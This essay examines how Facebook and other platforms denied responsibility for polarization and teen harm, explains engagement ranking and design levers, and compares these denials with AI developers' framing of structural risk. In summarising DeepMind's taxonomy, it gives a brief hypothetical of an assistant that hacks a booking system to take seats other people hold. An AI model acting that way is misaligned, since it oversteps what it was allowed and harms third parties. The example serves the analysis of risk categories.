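# Social media companies' denials of responsibility for polarization, and what they imply for AI developers and structural risk

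## What do structural risk, polarization and design lever mean?

A technology company disclaims responsibility when it says that society causes a harm critics trace to its product, or that others in society should fix it. Social media companies have made such claims for years about political polarization, misinformation and teenagers' mental health. Some AI developers now treat harms they call "structural" as outside their technical safety work, and critics have begun to compare the two positions.

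Such a disclaimer can be true. People hated their political opponents before Facebook existed, and plenty of teenagers were miserable before Instagram. But even if a harm comes mostly from other causes, that doesn't settle whether the company could have reduced it, or how anyone outside the company would know.

### Structural risk

Structural risk is harm that arises from the way many people, firms and states interact around AI, rather than from a single misuser or faulty system. The idea goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They give the example of the European railways in 1914, which ran as their builders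 intended. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilizing their armies. Some historians think this helped to start and widen the First World War, though others disagree.

A race between AI developers works the same way. Suppose several laboratories are building similar systems, and each would like more time for safety tests. A laboratory that waits alone may lose customers and investors to its competitors, so each cuts its testing short. If one holds out, the others still release their systems, and the public faces roughly the same danger. Mass displacement of workers, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention, can happen with even less wrongdoing. Once software becomes cheaper than staff, thousands of employers may each make a defensible decision to switch, and together put a great many people out of work at once. If one vendor refused to sell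 to them, most would buy from another.

With misuse or an accident, one agent, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. Structural risk is different because, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume, in many situations the level of risk would stay basically the same even if one agent acted differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

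Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divides AI risk more finely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks), distinguishes four areas of risk. Misuse means that a user deliberately instructs a system to do harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment means that the system knowingly acts against the developer's intent. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the accompanying blog post, gives the example of an assistant that is asked for cinema tickets and hacks the booking system to get seats other people already hold. A mistake is a harm the system did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because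 it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks, which the paper leaves out of its scope, are harms from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems that no change to one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented by itself.

Read literally, Shah and colleagues' definition is broader than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's from 2019. If one company could cut a harm by a third, the harm would still occur, so the company would not have prevented it, and it would count as structural under Shah and colleagues' wording. It would not count under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because the company would have changed the level of risk. Most of the harms in dispute between platforms and their critics are structural under the first definition but not the second.

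Real events also tend to mix the categories, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and felt pressed to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe rightly conclude that market and career pressure can cause what looks like a technical accident, but the company could still have left the brake on.

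In a comment under the forum post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper, wrote that "accident" sounds to him like an accusation (people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes), whereas "structural" sounds as if no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Another forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, says one could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that the category's boundaries would then be vague. Under that definition, a harm could be classified as structural even if a specific person or organization could have reduced it.

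### Two kinds of polarization

Political scientists use "polarization" for two things. Ideological polarization is the distance between the positions people hold on policy, such as taxes or immigration. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people who support the other party. The two are loosely related, and people who agree on nearly every policy may still loathe each other's party. In the formal model of *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025), animosity between left and right rises when voters' views spread apart around the line that divides the two camps, but it can also rise through other changes in the distribution of opinion.

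Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer". Survey respondents rate their own party and the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and the researcher subtracts the second rating from the first. Someone who gives her own party 80 and the other party 25 scores 55. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), American Democrats averaged 53.4 and Republicans 45.1. After talking with a chatbot, the averages were 47.2 and 39.9.

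The index falls when people warm to the other side or cool toward their own, so a drop of a few points doesn't by itself show which happened. Both happened in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026). In the "Outgroup-Agree" condition, the index fell by about 6 points, 5 of which came from greater warmth toward the other side. In "Ingroup-Disagree", it fell by about 3, almost entirely because participants felt less warmly about their own side. The experiment also shows that one kind of polarization can change much more than the other. Feelings moved most in "Outgroup-Agree", but the measure of polarized attitudes barely changed there, and the confidence interval for that change included zero.

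Some researchers do not subtract one rating from the other. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) had participants rate people who agreed and people who disagreed with a policy statement, kept only the lower of the two ratings, and recorded participants' own opinions separately on a five-point scale. A finding that a product "does not polarize" people therefore depends on what was measured, because an experiment that finds no change in policy opinions has not ruled out a change in hostility.

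### How a feed decides what people see

A social media feed holds more posts than most users will ever look at, so the order of posts decides much of what people read. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure cited by computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Position also matters on small services. On Paper Skygest, a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, the rate at which users liked or reposted an item depended strongly on how high it appeared, according to *Paper Skygest* (2026).

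The simplest order is chronological, newest first, from the accounts a user follows. Most large platforms have moved to engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely a user is to click, react, comment, share or keep watching. For each post that might appear, a machine-learning model predicts the chance of each action, and the platform combines the predictions into one score:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{a} w_a \cdot P(a \mid u,i)$$

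Here *u* is the user, *i* the post and *a* an action such as a like or a comment. *P* is the predicted chance that the user takes that action on seeing the post, and *w* is the weight the company gives the action. The post with the highest score goes to the top.

Changing the weights can change which post comes first even when the user's tastes and the model's predictions stay the same. In an invented example, the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a photograph of a friend's garden and a 1% chance that she will comment on it. For a post attacking a politician, the chances are 4% and 3%. If a like and a comment each have weight 1, the garden scores 0.11 and the attack 0.07, so the garden comes first. If the company raises the weight of a comment to 5, the garden scores 0.15 and the attack 0.19, so the attack comes first.

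Companies choose these weights. Facebook set its weights by hand under a metric it called "meaningful social interactions". Twitter published some of its code in 2023, and *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites a note in the files that, taken at face value, made a like worth half a retweet and a reply worth 27. X, as Twitter is now called, released a replacement in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the new model predicts fifteen actions, and blocks, mutes and reports count against a post, but the company withheld the weights' values.

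A full ranking system often has hundreds of terms beyond those in the formula, including scores for the quality of a post, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms. The paper also explains why companies keep engagement at the core. When several platforms kept groups of users on a nearly chronological feed for long periods, those users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to come back. At Twitter, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

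Chronological feeds have biases too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models such a feed by dividing a user's attention among followed accounts in proportion to how much each one posts, so the accounts that post most are seen most. A different ordering might not reduce a given harm, so its effect needs to be measured.

### Design levers

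A design lever is a change to a product that its maker can make alone and that measurably alters a harm. Changing how much weight comments get in ranking might be one. Persuading parents to supervise their children is not, since the maker cannot do that alone, and neither is a redesign that only changes how long people stay. In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking videos by clicks to ranking them by expected watch time, after the pursuit of clicks had filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. YouTube made that change alone, but showing that it was a design lever would also require a count of misleading thumbnails before and after.

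Narayanan doubts that engineers have much control over the effects of their algorithms. He describes platforms as complex systems, in which hostility or viral rumors arise from the interaction between ranking and the people who post, and small changes can have very large effects or almost none. In one of his simulations, making users 10% less likely to see a certain post hardly affected how far it spread, while a 20% reduction cut its reach tenfold. This is a serious reason to distrust confident predictions about what a change will do, but a weaker reason to think that nothing can be done, since the 20% reduction was itself a very powerful lever.

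A design lever can matter even when it affects only a small share of a harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country records 1,000,000 cases of some harm each year. One company's product causes 100,000 of them, and a design change would prevent half of those. The company can truthfully say that most of the problem lies elsewhere, because 90% of the cases have other causes. But the design change would still prevent 50,000 cases a year, or 5% of the total.

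The 10% is the firm's share of the cause, and the 5% is its power to reduce the harm. Companies and their critics often argue about the share when the decision depends on the power, and either can be larger than the other. A platform that shows a crisis line to a user searching for suicide methods may prevent a death it had no part in causing, so its power there exceeds its share. Competition can reduce a firm's power. If users who dislike the new design leave for a rival that kept the old one, and 20,000 of the prevented cases reappear there, the lever reduces total harm by 3% instead of 5%. If all 50,000 reappear, the lever has no effect on the total, and the harm is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's strict sense.

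Shares of responsibility can also be hard to define. If a kind of harassment needs both an angry public and a feed that circulates anger, removing either would stop it, so each is responsible for 100% of it. A company that points to the public's anger is then saying something true, but its own share is no smaller.

The evidence required also differs. To establish its share, a company needs to know how much of the harm would remain across society without its product. To measure a lever, it can give the new design to some users at random and compare them with users who keep the old one. Cunningham and colleagues describe such tests as routine, typically running for one or two weeks before a launch. They add that changes in ranking can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment, but seldom shift attitudes like polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. A null result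 from a short test could therefore mean either no effect or a small one that builds up over years. Outsiders who want to run the comparison need the company's cooperation or a workaround, such as paying people to stay off the platform for a few weeks.

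## How did platform companies argue that they were not responsible?

Executives at Facebook, Google and Twitter have given five main reasons why their companies should not be blamed for polarization, misinformation or teenagers' distress: users choose what they see, the harms are older than the products and have many causes, the research is mixed, a private company should not shape what people believe, and one company can do little by itself.

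The fullest defense is Nick Clegg's *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango*, an essay of about 5,000 words published on 31 March 2021. Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2018 and ran its global affairs. He was answering critics such as the makers of *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary that shows engineers turning dials to manipulate a teenage boy through his phone.

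### Users choose what they see

Clegg compares a Facebook feed to a dinner that a couple makes together, where one person buys the ingredients and the other decides what to cook with them. In his comparison, Facebook's users supply the ingredients by choosing friends, pages and groups, and the ranking system puts the resulting posts in order. He calls this "a dynamic partnership between people and algorithms". In the full text, which SmartCompany republished, he also acknowledges that Facebook's managers set the algorithm's parameters and decide which content the platform allows.

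The cook in Clegg's comparison has more influence than he seems to want. He says the average user has thousands of posts waiting at any time. Facebook's system therefore picks which small part of what she "bought" a user sees if she reads a hundred of them. Users also don't do all the shopping. Clegg mentions that Facebook had recently stopped recommending political groups to Americans, so presumably some people had joined such groups because Facebook suggested them.

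Andrew Bosworth, a longtime Facebook executive, put the argument more bluntly in December 2021, when an interviewer asked him about false claims about Covid vaccines. "Individual humans are the ones who choose to believe or not believe a thing," he said, according to Axios' *Facebook exec blames society for COVID misinformation* (2021). The Hill's *Facebook exec says 'people,' not platform, to blame for vaccine misinformation* reports that he said "You can't put that on me," arguing that Facebook had run probably the biggest Covid vaccine campaign in the world and that some people who got real information from a real source still chose not to accept it.

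An adult who sees accurate information and rejects it has made her own decision. Bosworth's reasoning applies less well to how a rumor reaches her, though. Someone chose to share it, but that person's friends did not choose to receive it, and the ranking affects how many of them see it.

In a November 2016 interview transcribed by Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, Facebook's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that almost everyone on Facebook has some friends on the other political side, and that the biggest filter is that people don't click on what those friends post. But a ranking system that predicts clicks learns from the posts a user ignores and shows her fewer like them. The user's habit and the company's formula reinforce each other, so it's hard to say how much of the filtering is due to the user alone.

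The most direct reply to Clegg, media researcher Elinor Carmi's *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's myth of the empowered user* (2021), lists ten things people would have to know to exercise the control he describes, including that Facebook tracks them on other websites and keeps changing its feed's priorities. Carmi also responds to his tango metaphor by pointing out that in most styles one dancer leads and the other follows. She and her colleagues had surveyed British adults and run dozens of focus groups. They found that most people did not know what data are, lacked the confidence to change their privacy settings, and saw no point in doing so because the companies would change them anyway. About half liked personalized services, yet more than 90% did not want companies to track their behavior over time, which personalization requires.

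Carmi's survey dealt with data and privacy, so it doesn't show how much a feed shapes anyone's politics. But it weakens the case for Clegg's remedy, which was mostly more controls. Facebook was introducing a "Favorites" tool and a bar for switching to a chronological feed, an option that had existed for some time but that, Clegg admits, "hasn't always been easy to find". People who find settings confusing or pointless won't use most of these controls.

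Clegg kept to his position after leaving Meta in 2025. At an event held that September by the debate organizer Intelligence Squared, he drew on *How to Save the Internet*, the book he published that year, to argue that the charges against social media were overblown, including the charge that algorithms polarize, manipulate and harm adults and children. In another interview he called it "patronising" to claim that platforms have a significant influence, because "people have agency". Carrigan, in *Hostility to the techno-determinism as intellectual alibi for political and social harms*, calls this a straw man. He concedes that some critics talk as if feeds hijack people's minds, but says Clegg uses that extreme claim to dismiss every claim about platform power. Carrigan's argument is stronger. A shop that moves its sweets next to the till may well sell more of them without taking away anyone's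 free will.

### The harm is older than the product

In July 2020, while advertisers were criticizing Facebook for leaving up controversial posts by President Trump, Clegg (2020) wrote in *Facebook Does Not Benefit from Hate* that platforms "hold up a mirror to society". According to the U.S. House of Representatives hearing record, Zuckerberg told Congress on 25 March 2021 that polarization "was rising in America long before social networks were even invented" and that it was stable or falling in many other countries where people use social networks heavily. He blamed mainly "a political and media environment that drives Americans apart".

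The argument is strongest when it includes a finding Clegg cites, that polarization in the United States grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. If social media were the main cause, polarization should have begun after social media did, grown wherever social media grew, and been worst among the heaviest users. On Zuckerberg's and Clegg's reading of the research, none of these predictions holds.

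That is good evidence that something else is the main cause, but much weaker evidence that Facebook made no difference. Polarization might have risen less, or fallen faster, with a different feed or none. People who are rarely online may also pick up hostility from politicians and television hosts who react to what spreads online.

Clegg also points to private messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, which carry plenty of polarizing material without a ranking algorithm. He concludes that "deeper and more complex societal forces" are at work. The example shows that people will send each other such material without algorithmic ranking, but it does not show how much ranking adds.

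The New York Review of Books' *Flacking for Facebook* objects to the claim that Facebook is a mirror of society, because the company's algorithms and policies profoundly influence "what we do and don't see in the mirror". For example, Clegg writes in his essay that in 2018 Facebook began to favor posts from friends, family and groups over posts from pages, and that people then spent 50 million fewer hours a day on the site. That drop came from a change in the company's ranking weights, not from a sudden change in society.

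The executives also stressed how little of the content was political or hateful. In his written statement for the same hearing, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg (2021) said that political posts made up about 6% of what Americans saw in their feeds, and hateful content less than 0.08%. If 7 or 8 views in 10,000 were hateful, a person who scrolls past 200 posts a day would see roughly one hateful post a week. But this estimate counts only what Facebook classed as hateful, and a post that ridicules the other party's voters can comply with every rule and still add to affective polarization.

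Clegg's claim that Facebook merely reflects society is less plausible if the company profits from hateful or divisive content, so he spends much of the essay on its incentives. Most of its revenue comes from advertisers, who don't want their brands next to hate, and in 2020 several household names boycotted the site. He adds that Facebook demotes clickbait and sensational health claims. The New York Review of Books responds that most of the advertising money comes from small businesses that can't afford to leave, and cites a 2018 internal memo about how divisive content attracts users. The boycott shows that advertisers object to hate speech, but it is less clear whether they mind appearing next to ordinary partisan quarrels, which are far more common.

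Zuckerberg's claims about causes became narrower over time. On 10 November 2016, two days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, he said it was "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on Facebook had influenced the result in any way. He argued that hoaxes were a very small part of the content and had existed before Facebook, and that voters decide from their lived experience. He also asked why there would be fake news on one side and not the other. But false stories on both sides need not cancel out, and a small share of content may be enough to matter when an election is close. At the time, six in ten Americans got at least some news from social media (Ortutay, *Zuckerberg*, 2016).

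In an October 2019 speech at Georgetown University, Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that when a company serves billions of people, even a very small percentage of them can do a lot of harm (Facebook, *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression*, 2019). In 2021 he told Congress that America's divisions were "primarily" the result of politics and the media. In five years he had gone from denying any influence on an election to denying that social networks were the main source of division. The later claim is far easier to defend, but it leaves room for the companies to be partly responsible.

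Meta made a similar argument about teenagers in March 2026, after a Los Angeles jury found it and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. "Teen mental health is profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app," a spokesperson said, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges in landmark social media*. At the trial, the companies had pointed to her family history, learning disabilities and difficulties at home and school, and their lawyers had argued that she turned to the apps to cope. This last argument deserves weight, because if unhappy teenagers use their phones more, unhappiness and phone use will be correlated even where phones cause no harm. But an app that a teenager uses to cope can also make her worse, and a therapist who had treated the young woman testified that activity on the platforms could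 "make or break her mood".

Meta's sentence also changes the subject from one teenager to all teenagers. Someone can show that Instagram harmed one girl without showing that it explains the mental health of a generation.

Google, YouTube's parent company, instead said the verdict misrepresented YouTube, "which is a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site". But the case was about how the companies had designed their products, and a feature built to keep a child watching works the same way whatever its owner calls the service. Some complaints about social media, such as that users compare themselves with classmates, may fit YouTube less well.

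### The evidence is mixed

At Georgetown, Zuckerberg said that much of the research he had seen was "mixed" and suggested that the internet could reduce some aspects of polarization. Clegg's essay cited several studies. A Stanford study of nine countries over 40 years found that polarization rose in some before Facebook existed and fell in others as Facebook spread. A Harvard study traced disinformation about the 2020 election mainly to political elites and mass media, with social media in a secondary role. Research from Pew and the Reuters Institute suggested that social media users meet a wider range of opinions than people who rely on other media.

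Clegg's most useful evidence is an experiment in which Stanford researchers had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. Those who left became less polarized on political issues but also less informed about the news, and their dislike of the opposing party did not fall significantly. Clegg reads this as a reason to doubt the critics, but the result is mixed because one kind of polarization did fall, and four weeks is a short test. His other evidence also has limits. For example, seeing more of the other side's opinions does not necessarily make people like those who hold them.

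Clegg concludes only that the research does not support the idea that social media is "the unambiguous driver of polarisation that many assert". Few careful critics need to claim that much, because a change in ranking is justified if the feed probably contributes something to polarization and the change would prevent more harm than it causes. But a company that rebuilds its product on a hunch may make matters worse, as the loss of news knowledge in the deactivation study suggests, so Clegg is entitled to ask for evidence before everyone agrees on what is to blame.

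But Facebook controlled much of the evidence. In an interview for Platformer, *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, the technology journalist Casey Newton told Clegg that much of the best data was at Facebook and questioned whether the company had an incentive to dig too deeply. Clegg agreed that outsiders needed more data. He said Facebook had funded more than 40 academic institutions in the previous year and had given researchers unprecedented amounts of data for a study of the 2020 election. He also said he had deliberately cited only independent research in the essay. That made his list more credible, but it left out Facebook's internal research on the question, some of which is hard to reconcile with his account.

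### A private company should not decide what people believe

Zuckerberg made this his main theme at Georgetown. He defended Facebook's decision not to fact-check politicians' advertisements by saying, "I believe people should decide what is credible, not tech companies."

Zuckerberg argued that citizens in a democracy have to be able to hear one another and judge for themselves, and that past limits on speech often fell hardest on people with little power, including civil rights protesters. He also said that lines are hard to draw. A ban on advertisements by candidates, for example, would raise the question of whether to ban those about immigration or health care too. Moderators also have to tell, in more than 100 languages, whether someone is sharing a video of a racist attack to condemn it or to encourage others to copy it. Zuckerberg added that Facebook should not be making so many important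 decisions about speech, and promised an independent Oversight Board with the power to overrule it.

This is a serious argument against letting a company decide what is true, but a much weaker one against changing a ranking formula, since Facebook has to put posts in some order and every order favors someone. Zuckerberg partly accepted this in the same speech, when he said that Facebook had "an important role" in designing systems that do not encourage polarizing content. He also preferred measures that do not require judging what is true, such as removing fake accounts and making people who run political advertisements prove their identity, and giving comments less weight in the ranking would not require such judgments either.

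In practice Facebook did act on false claims. Zuckerberg's 2021 testimony describes a programme of 80 independent fact-checking partners. When one of them rated a post false, Facebook added a warning and showed the post to fewer people, which the company said cut future views by more than 80% on average. That figure covers only views after the rating, by which time a fast-moving hoax may have reached most of its audience. Still, by its own count, Facebook could sharply reduce how many people saw a claim without judging its truth itself.

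Clegg returns to the theme in *How to Save the Internet*. In a passage quoted in a hostile review, The Liberati's *Tech and the future part one* (2026), he describes politics as a competition between different stories about how things should be. On that view, a company that promotes one story over the others is taking a political side. In the 2021 essay, Clegg says democratically elected lawmakers should set the rules. The New York Review of Books doubts his good faith. Shortly before the essay appeared, Australia's government had proposed a law that would make Facebook pay for news. Facebook responded by removing news from its platform in Australia, along with some pages offering health information and support for victims of domestic violence. It restored them only after the government made concessions.

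### One company cannot act alone

In its strict form, the argument is that if Facebook were less engaging, users would move to a rival app and the harm would move with them. The harm would then be structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

The executives tended to make looser claims. Zuckerberg said at Georgetown that the other big platforms and most of the media ran the same unchecked political advertisements. He also warned that six of the ten largest internet platforms were now Chinese, whereas almost all had been American a decade earlier, and that Chinese companies might end up setting the rules for speech. In 2021 he told Congress that America's divisions weren't something "that tech companies alone can fix". Clegg wrote that even if Facebook ceased to exist, nobody could uninvent social media. These are reasons to think that Facebook's efforts would not be enough, which is much weaker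 than saying they would achieve nothing.

The 2018 change to the feed counts against the strong version of the argument. According to Clegg, Zuckerberg expected it to reduce the time people spent on the site, and it did, and the company's market value fell by billions of dollars. Yet Facebook made the change alone and went on to thrive. The reduction of fifty million hours a day came to a couple of minutes for each of its well over a billion users. Clegg does not say whether people spent those minutes on rival apps, so it is unclear how much of any benefit was lost that way.

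At the 2021 hearing, Mike Doyle, who chaired it, cited a report that just 12 accounts produced 65% of the vaccine disinformation on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. He did not name the report, and the figure may depend heavily on which posts its writers counted. But if it was roughly right, the problem was unusually concentrated, and each company could have closed those accounts on its own service without waiting for the others. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, said yes when asked whether he would take them down. Zuckerberg said his team would have to look at the exact examples first.

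### What the executives conceded

Doyle had begun by asking for a yes or no on whether the platforms bore some responsibility for spreading the disinformation that led to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Zuckerberg talked about building effective systems, and Sundar Pichai of Google called it "a complex question". Dorsey said "Yes", but added that one also had to consider a broader ecosystem. Pressed further, Zuckerberg put the responsibility on the people who broke the law and on those, including the president, who had told them the election was rigged. Clegg conceded a little more when he spoke to Newton, saying, "I don't want to somehow pretend that social media does not play a part."

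Both men also asked for regulation. Zuckerberg proposed to Congress that large platforms should keep their immunity under Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for users' posts, only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful content. Such a law would have done little about polarization, because most polarizing posts are legal. For harmful but legal content, he suggested more transparency and offered Facebook's own quarterly reports as a model. Clegg told an American television interviewer that Facebook's algorithms "should be held to account, if necessary, by regulation", according to National Technology News' *Facebook algorithms 'should be held to account', Nick Clegg*. In the same interview, he couldn't say whether they had amplified the voices of the Capitol attackers. In Thought Economics' *How to Save the Internet*, an interview about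 the book, he calls the idea that all regulation constrains innovation "ludicrous".

Tim Kendall, who had worked on social media services himself, was much harsher in testimony to the same House committee. In *Testimony of Tim Kendall*, he said that the services he and others had built "have served to tear people apart with alarming speed and intensity" and that he felt ashamed. His regret is not a measurement of the services' effects, and neither was Zuckerberg's confidence in 2016.

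## What did Facebook's own research on polarization and misinformation show?

The internal research that Clegg left out of his essay became public in two stages. In May 2020, two Wall Street Journal reporters described presentations and memos that Facebook's staff had written between 2016 and 2018. In autumn 2021, the Journal, followed by a consortium of 17 news organizations, reported on a much larger set of documents that Frances Haugen, a data scientist at Facebook, had copied before leaving the company in May. The papers on polarization and misinformation record what staff measured and proposed, and sometimes which executive rejected a proposal.

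### Joining extremist groups

In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at Facebook, studied large German political groups on the site. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) report in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* that she found extremist content thriving in more than a third of them. Much of it was racist, conspiratorial or pro-Russian, and a small set of hyperactive users had an outsized influence. Most of the groups were private or secret, so outsiders were unlikely to notice the content. According to Lee's presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools," and most of that activity came from two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

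Critics have since repeated the figure less precisely. In Senate testimony, Kornbluh (2021), of the German Marshall Fund think tank, gave it as the share of extremist groups' new members in 2016. Frank Pallone, who chaired the House committee that questioned Zuckerberg in March 2021, spoke of 64% of the groups' members. Lee's figure is a share of joins and comes from a study of German groups, although other employees told Horwitz and Seetharaman that the problem was not unique to Germany.

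Recommendations also don't cause every join that comes through them. Some people were probably already looking for such a group and clicked the suggestion because it was quicker than searching. If half of the people who joined through recommendations would have found the group anyway, ending recommendations would have prevented 32% of joins instead of 64%. That would still be a very large effect for a design change. Lee's number doesn't measure whether people's views changed after they joined, but it is evidence against Clegg's picture of users who make all the choices themselves.

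Facebook declined to tell the Journal how it had dealt with Lee's finding. "We've learned a lot since 2016 and are not the same company today," a spokeswoman said. The day after the story appeared, Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of Facebook's "integrity" work against harmful content, replied in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020). He wrote that Facebook no longer recommended pages and groups that repeatedly broke its rules or shared claims that fact-checkers had rated false. Zuckerberg acknowledged to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021) that he had seen the German study, and said that Facebook had since stopped recommending civic and political groups. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff that October, Facebook said it would permanently stop recommending civic, political and new groups.

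Rosen's restrictions applied to repeat offenders, so they could miss extreme groups that did not break the rules very often. The permanent ban is much closer to a fix, but it came more than four years after Lee's presentation and works only if Facebook can tell which groups are political. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes how hard that was during the protests that followed George Floyd's murder, when many neighborhood groups became political and the company struggled to classify groups less than two weeks old. Facebook therefore stopped recommending any group less than 21 days old.

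The ban also covered only groups, while Facebook recommended pages too. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, which describes what Haugen's lawyers sent to the US financial regulator, cites an internal experiment in which staff created test accounts that followed mainstream conservative pages, such as those of Fox News and Donald Trump. Facebook began recommending polarizing content to these accounts after one day and conspiracy pages after two. A few test accounts can't show how many real users got such suggestions. The experiment also can't show how well later restrictions worked, which someone at Facebook would have to measure by repeating Lee's count.

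### Common Ground

Over much of 2017 and 2018, Chris Cox, then Facebook's chief product officer, backed two efforts to deal with division on the site, a task force called Common Ground and a set of "Integrity Teams". The Integrity Teams worked on fake news, spam and clickbait, and dealt with polarization indirectly.

The best-known sentence from this period comes from a slide in a 2018 presentation to senior executives: "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." According to the slide, if nobody intervened, Facebook would show users more and more divisive content to hold their attention. The slide is good evidence that some staff had reached this conclusion and told their superiors. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because Horwitz and Seetharaman don't describe the data behind it, though they do for Lee's count of joins.

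Common Ground's data scientists found that some groups, often about hobbies, brought people from different backgrounds together constructively, while others seemed to encourage members to fight, spread falsehoods or demonize outsiders. The team saw the problem as the vilification of opponents, which is close to affective polarization, and decided not to police opinions or try to change anyone's beliefs.

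The team's proposals were modest. If two members of a parenting group began to fight about vaccines, the moderators could move the argument into a temporary subgroup or limit how often people posted about it. The team also suggested recommending a wider range of groups than people would normally come across. In a mid-2018 document, it warned that such features might reduce engagement. It called some of them "antigrowth" and said they would require Facebook to "take a moral stance".

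Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief and a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, thought efforts to make conversations more civil were "paternalistic", according to people who heard him. He was also concerned about unequal political effects. The Integrity Teams had found more accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a neutral-looking step such as reducing clickbait headlines affected conservative posts more.

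Kaplan had a point about paternalism when a proposal required Facebook to judge political content, as with a proposed classification system for "hyperpolarized" material. Negative reviews from the policy team ended that project. His objection is much weaker against a tool that lets a parenting group's own moderators set an argument aside. The worry about unequal effects was also reasonable, since Republicans already accused the company of bias. But if one side posts more clickbait, any effective measure against clickbait will affect that side more, and leaving the clickbait alone favors that side.

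Every significant new ranking change for integrity needed approval from engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments. Staff nicknamed the process "Eat Your Veggies". Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set it up, said it addressed a reasonable concern that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. When the departments couldn't agree, they took the question to Zuckerberg.

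### Sparing Sharing

One question that reached him concerned hyperactive users. Facebook's ranking relied on counts of interactions, so a user who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence over what spread than a user who did so on 15. In a hypothetical community of 1,000 people, if 10 interact with 1,500 posts each and the other 990 interact with 15 each, the 10 produce 15,000 interactions and everyone else produces 14,850. The most active 1% would then have slightly more influence than the other 99% combined.

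The Integrity Teams found that these accounts were far more partisan than the average user's. Some were on the site for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested they were bots or people working in shifts. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system before he joined Facebook in January 2017, led the team that proposed a remedy called "Sparing Sharing". It would have reduced the spread of content that hyperactive users disproportionately favored. Posts popular with the far right and far left would have lost the most reach, and people in the middle would have gained influence. Facebook's data scientists thought it would also help against spam and coordinated manipulation like Russia's in 2016.

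Kaplan and other executives objected that the proposal would punish people for being enthusiastic. According to people who heard him, Kaplan asked what would happen to a troop of Girl Scouts who became super-sharers to sell cookies. He later said he didn't remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Some honest users would have lost reach, but hyperactive users were already drowning out everybody else under the existing system.

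Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting. People briefed on it said he told the team to go ahead but to cut the weighting by 80%, and asked them not to bring him anything like that again. Horwitz and Seetharaman don't give the formula, but an invented example shows how such a cut could leave the ranking of posts unchanged. Suppose a post that hyperactive users love scores 300, a post with broader appeal scores 200, and the full version of Sparing Sharing would halve the first score. The first post would fall to 150 and rank below the second. With the 80% cut, it would lose only 10%, fall to 270 and still rank first.

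At the 2021 hearing, Pallone asked Zuckerberg about this decision, but misstated it as a cut "to 80 percent", which would have left the measure nearly intact. Zuckerberg said he had reviewed the proposal along with many others and didn't remember that detail.

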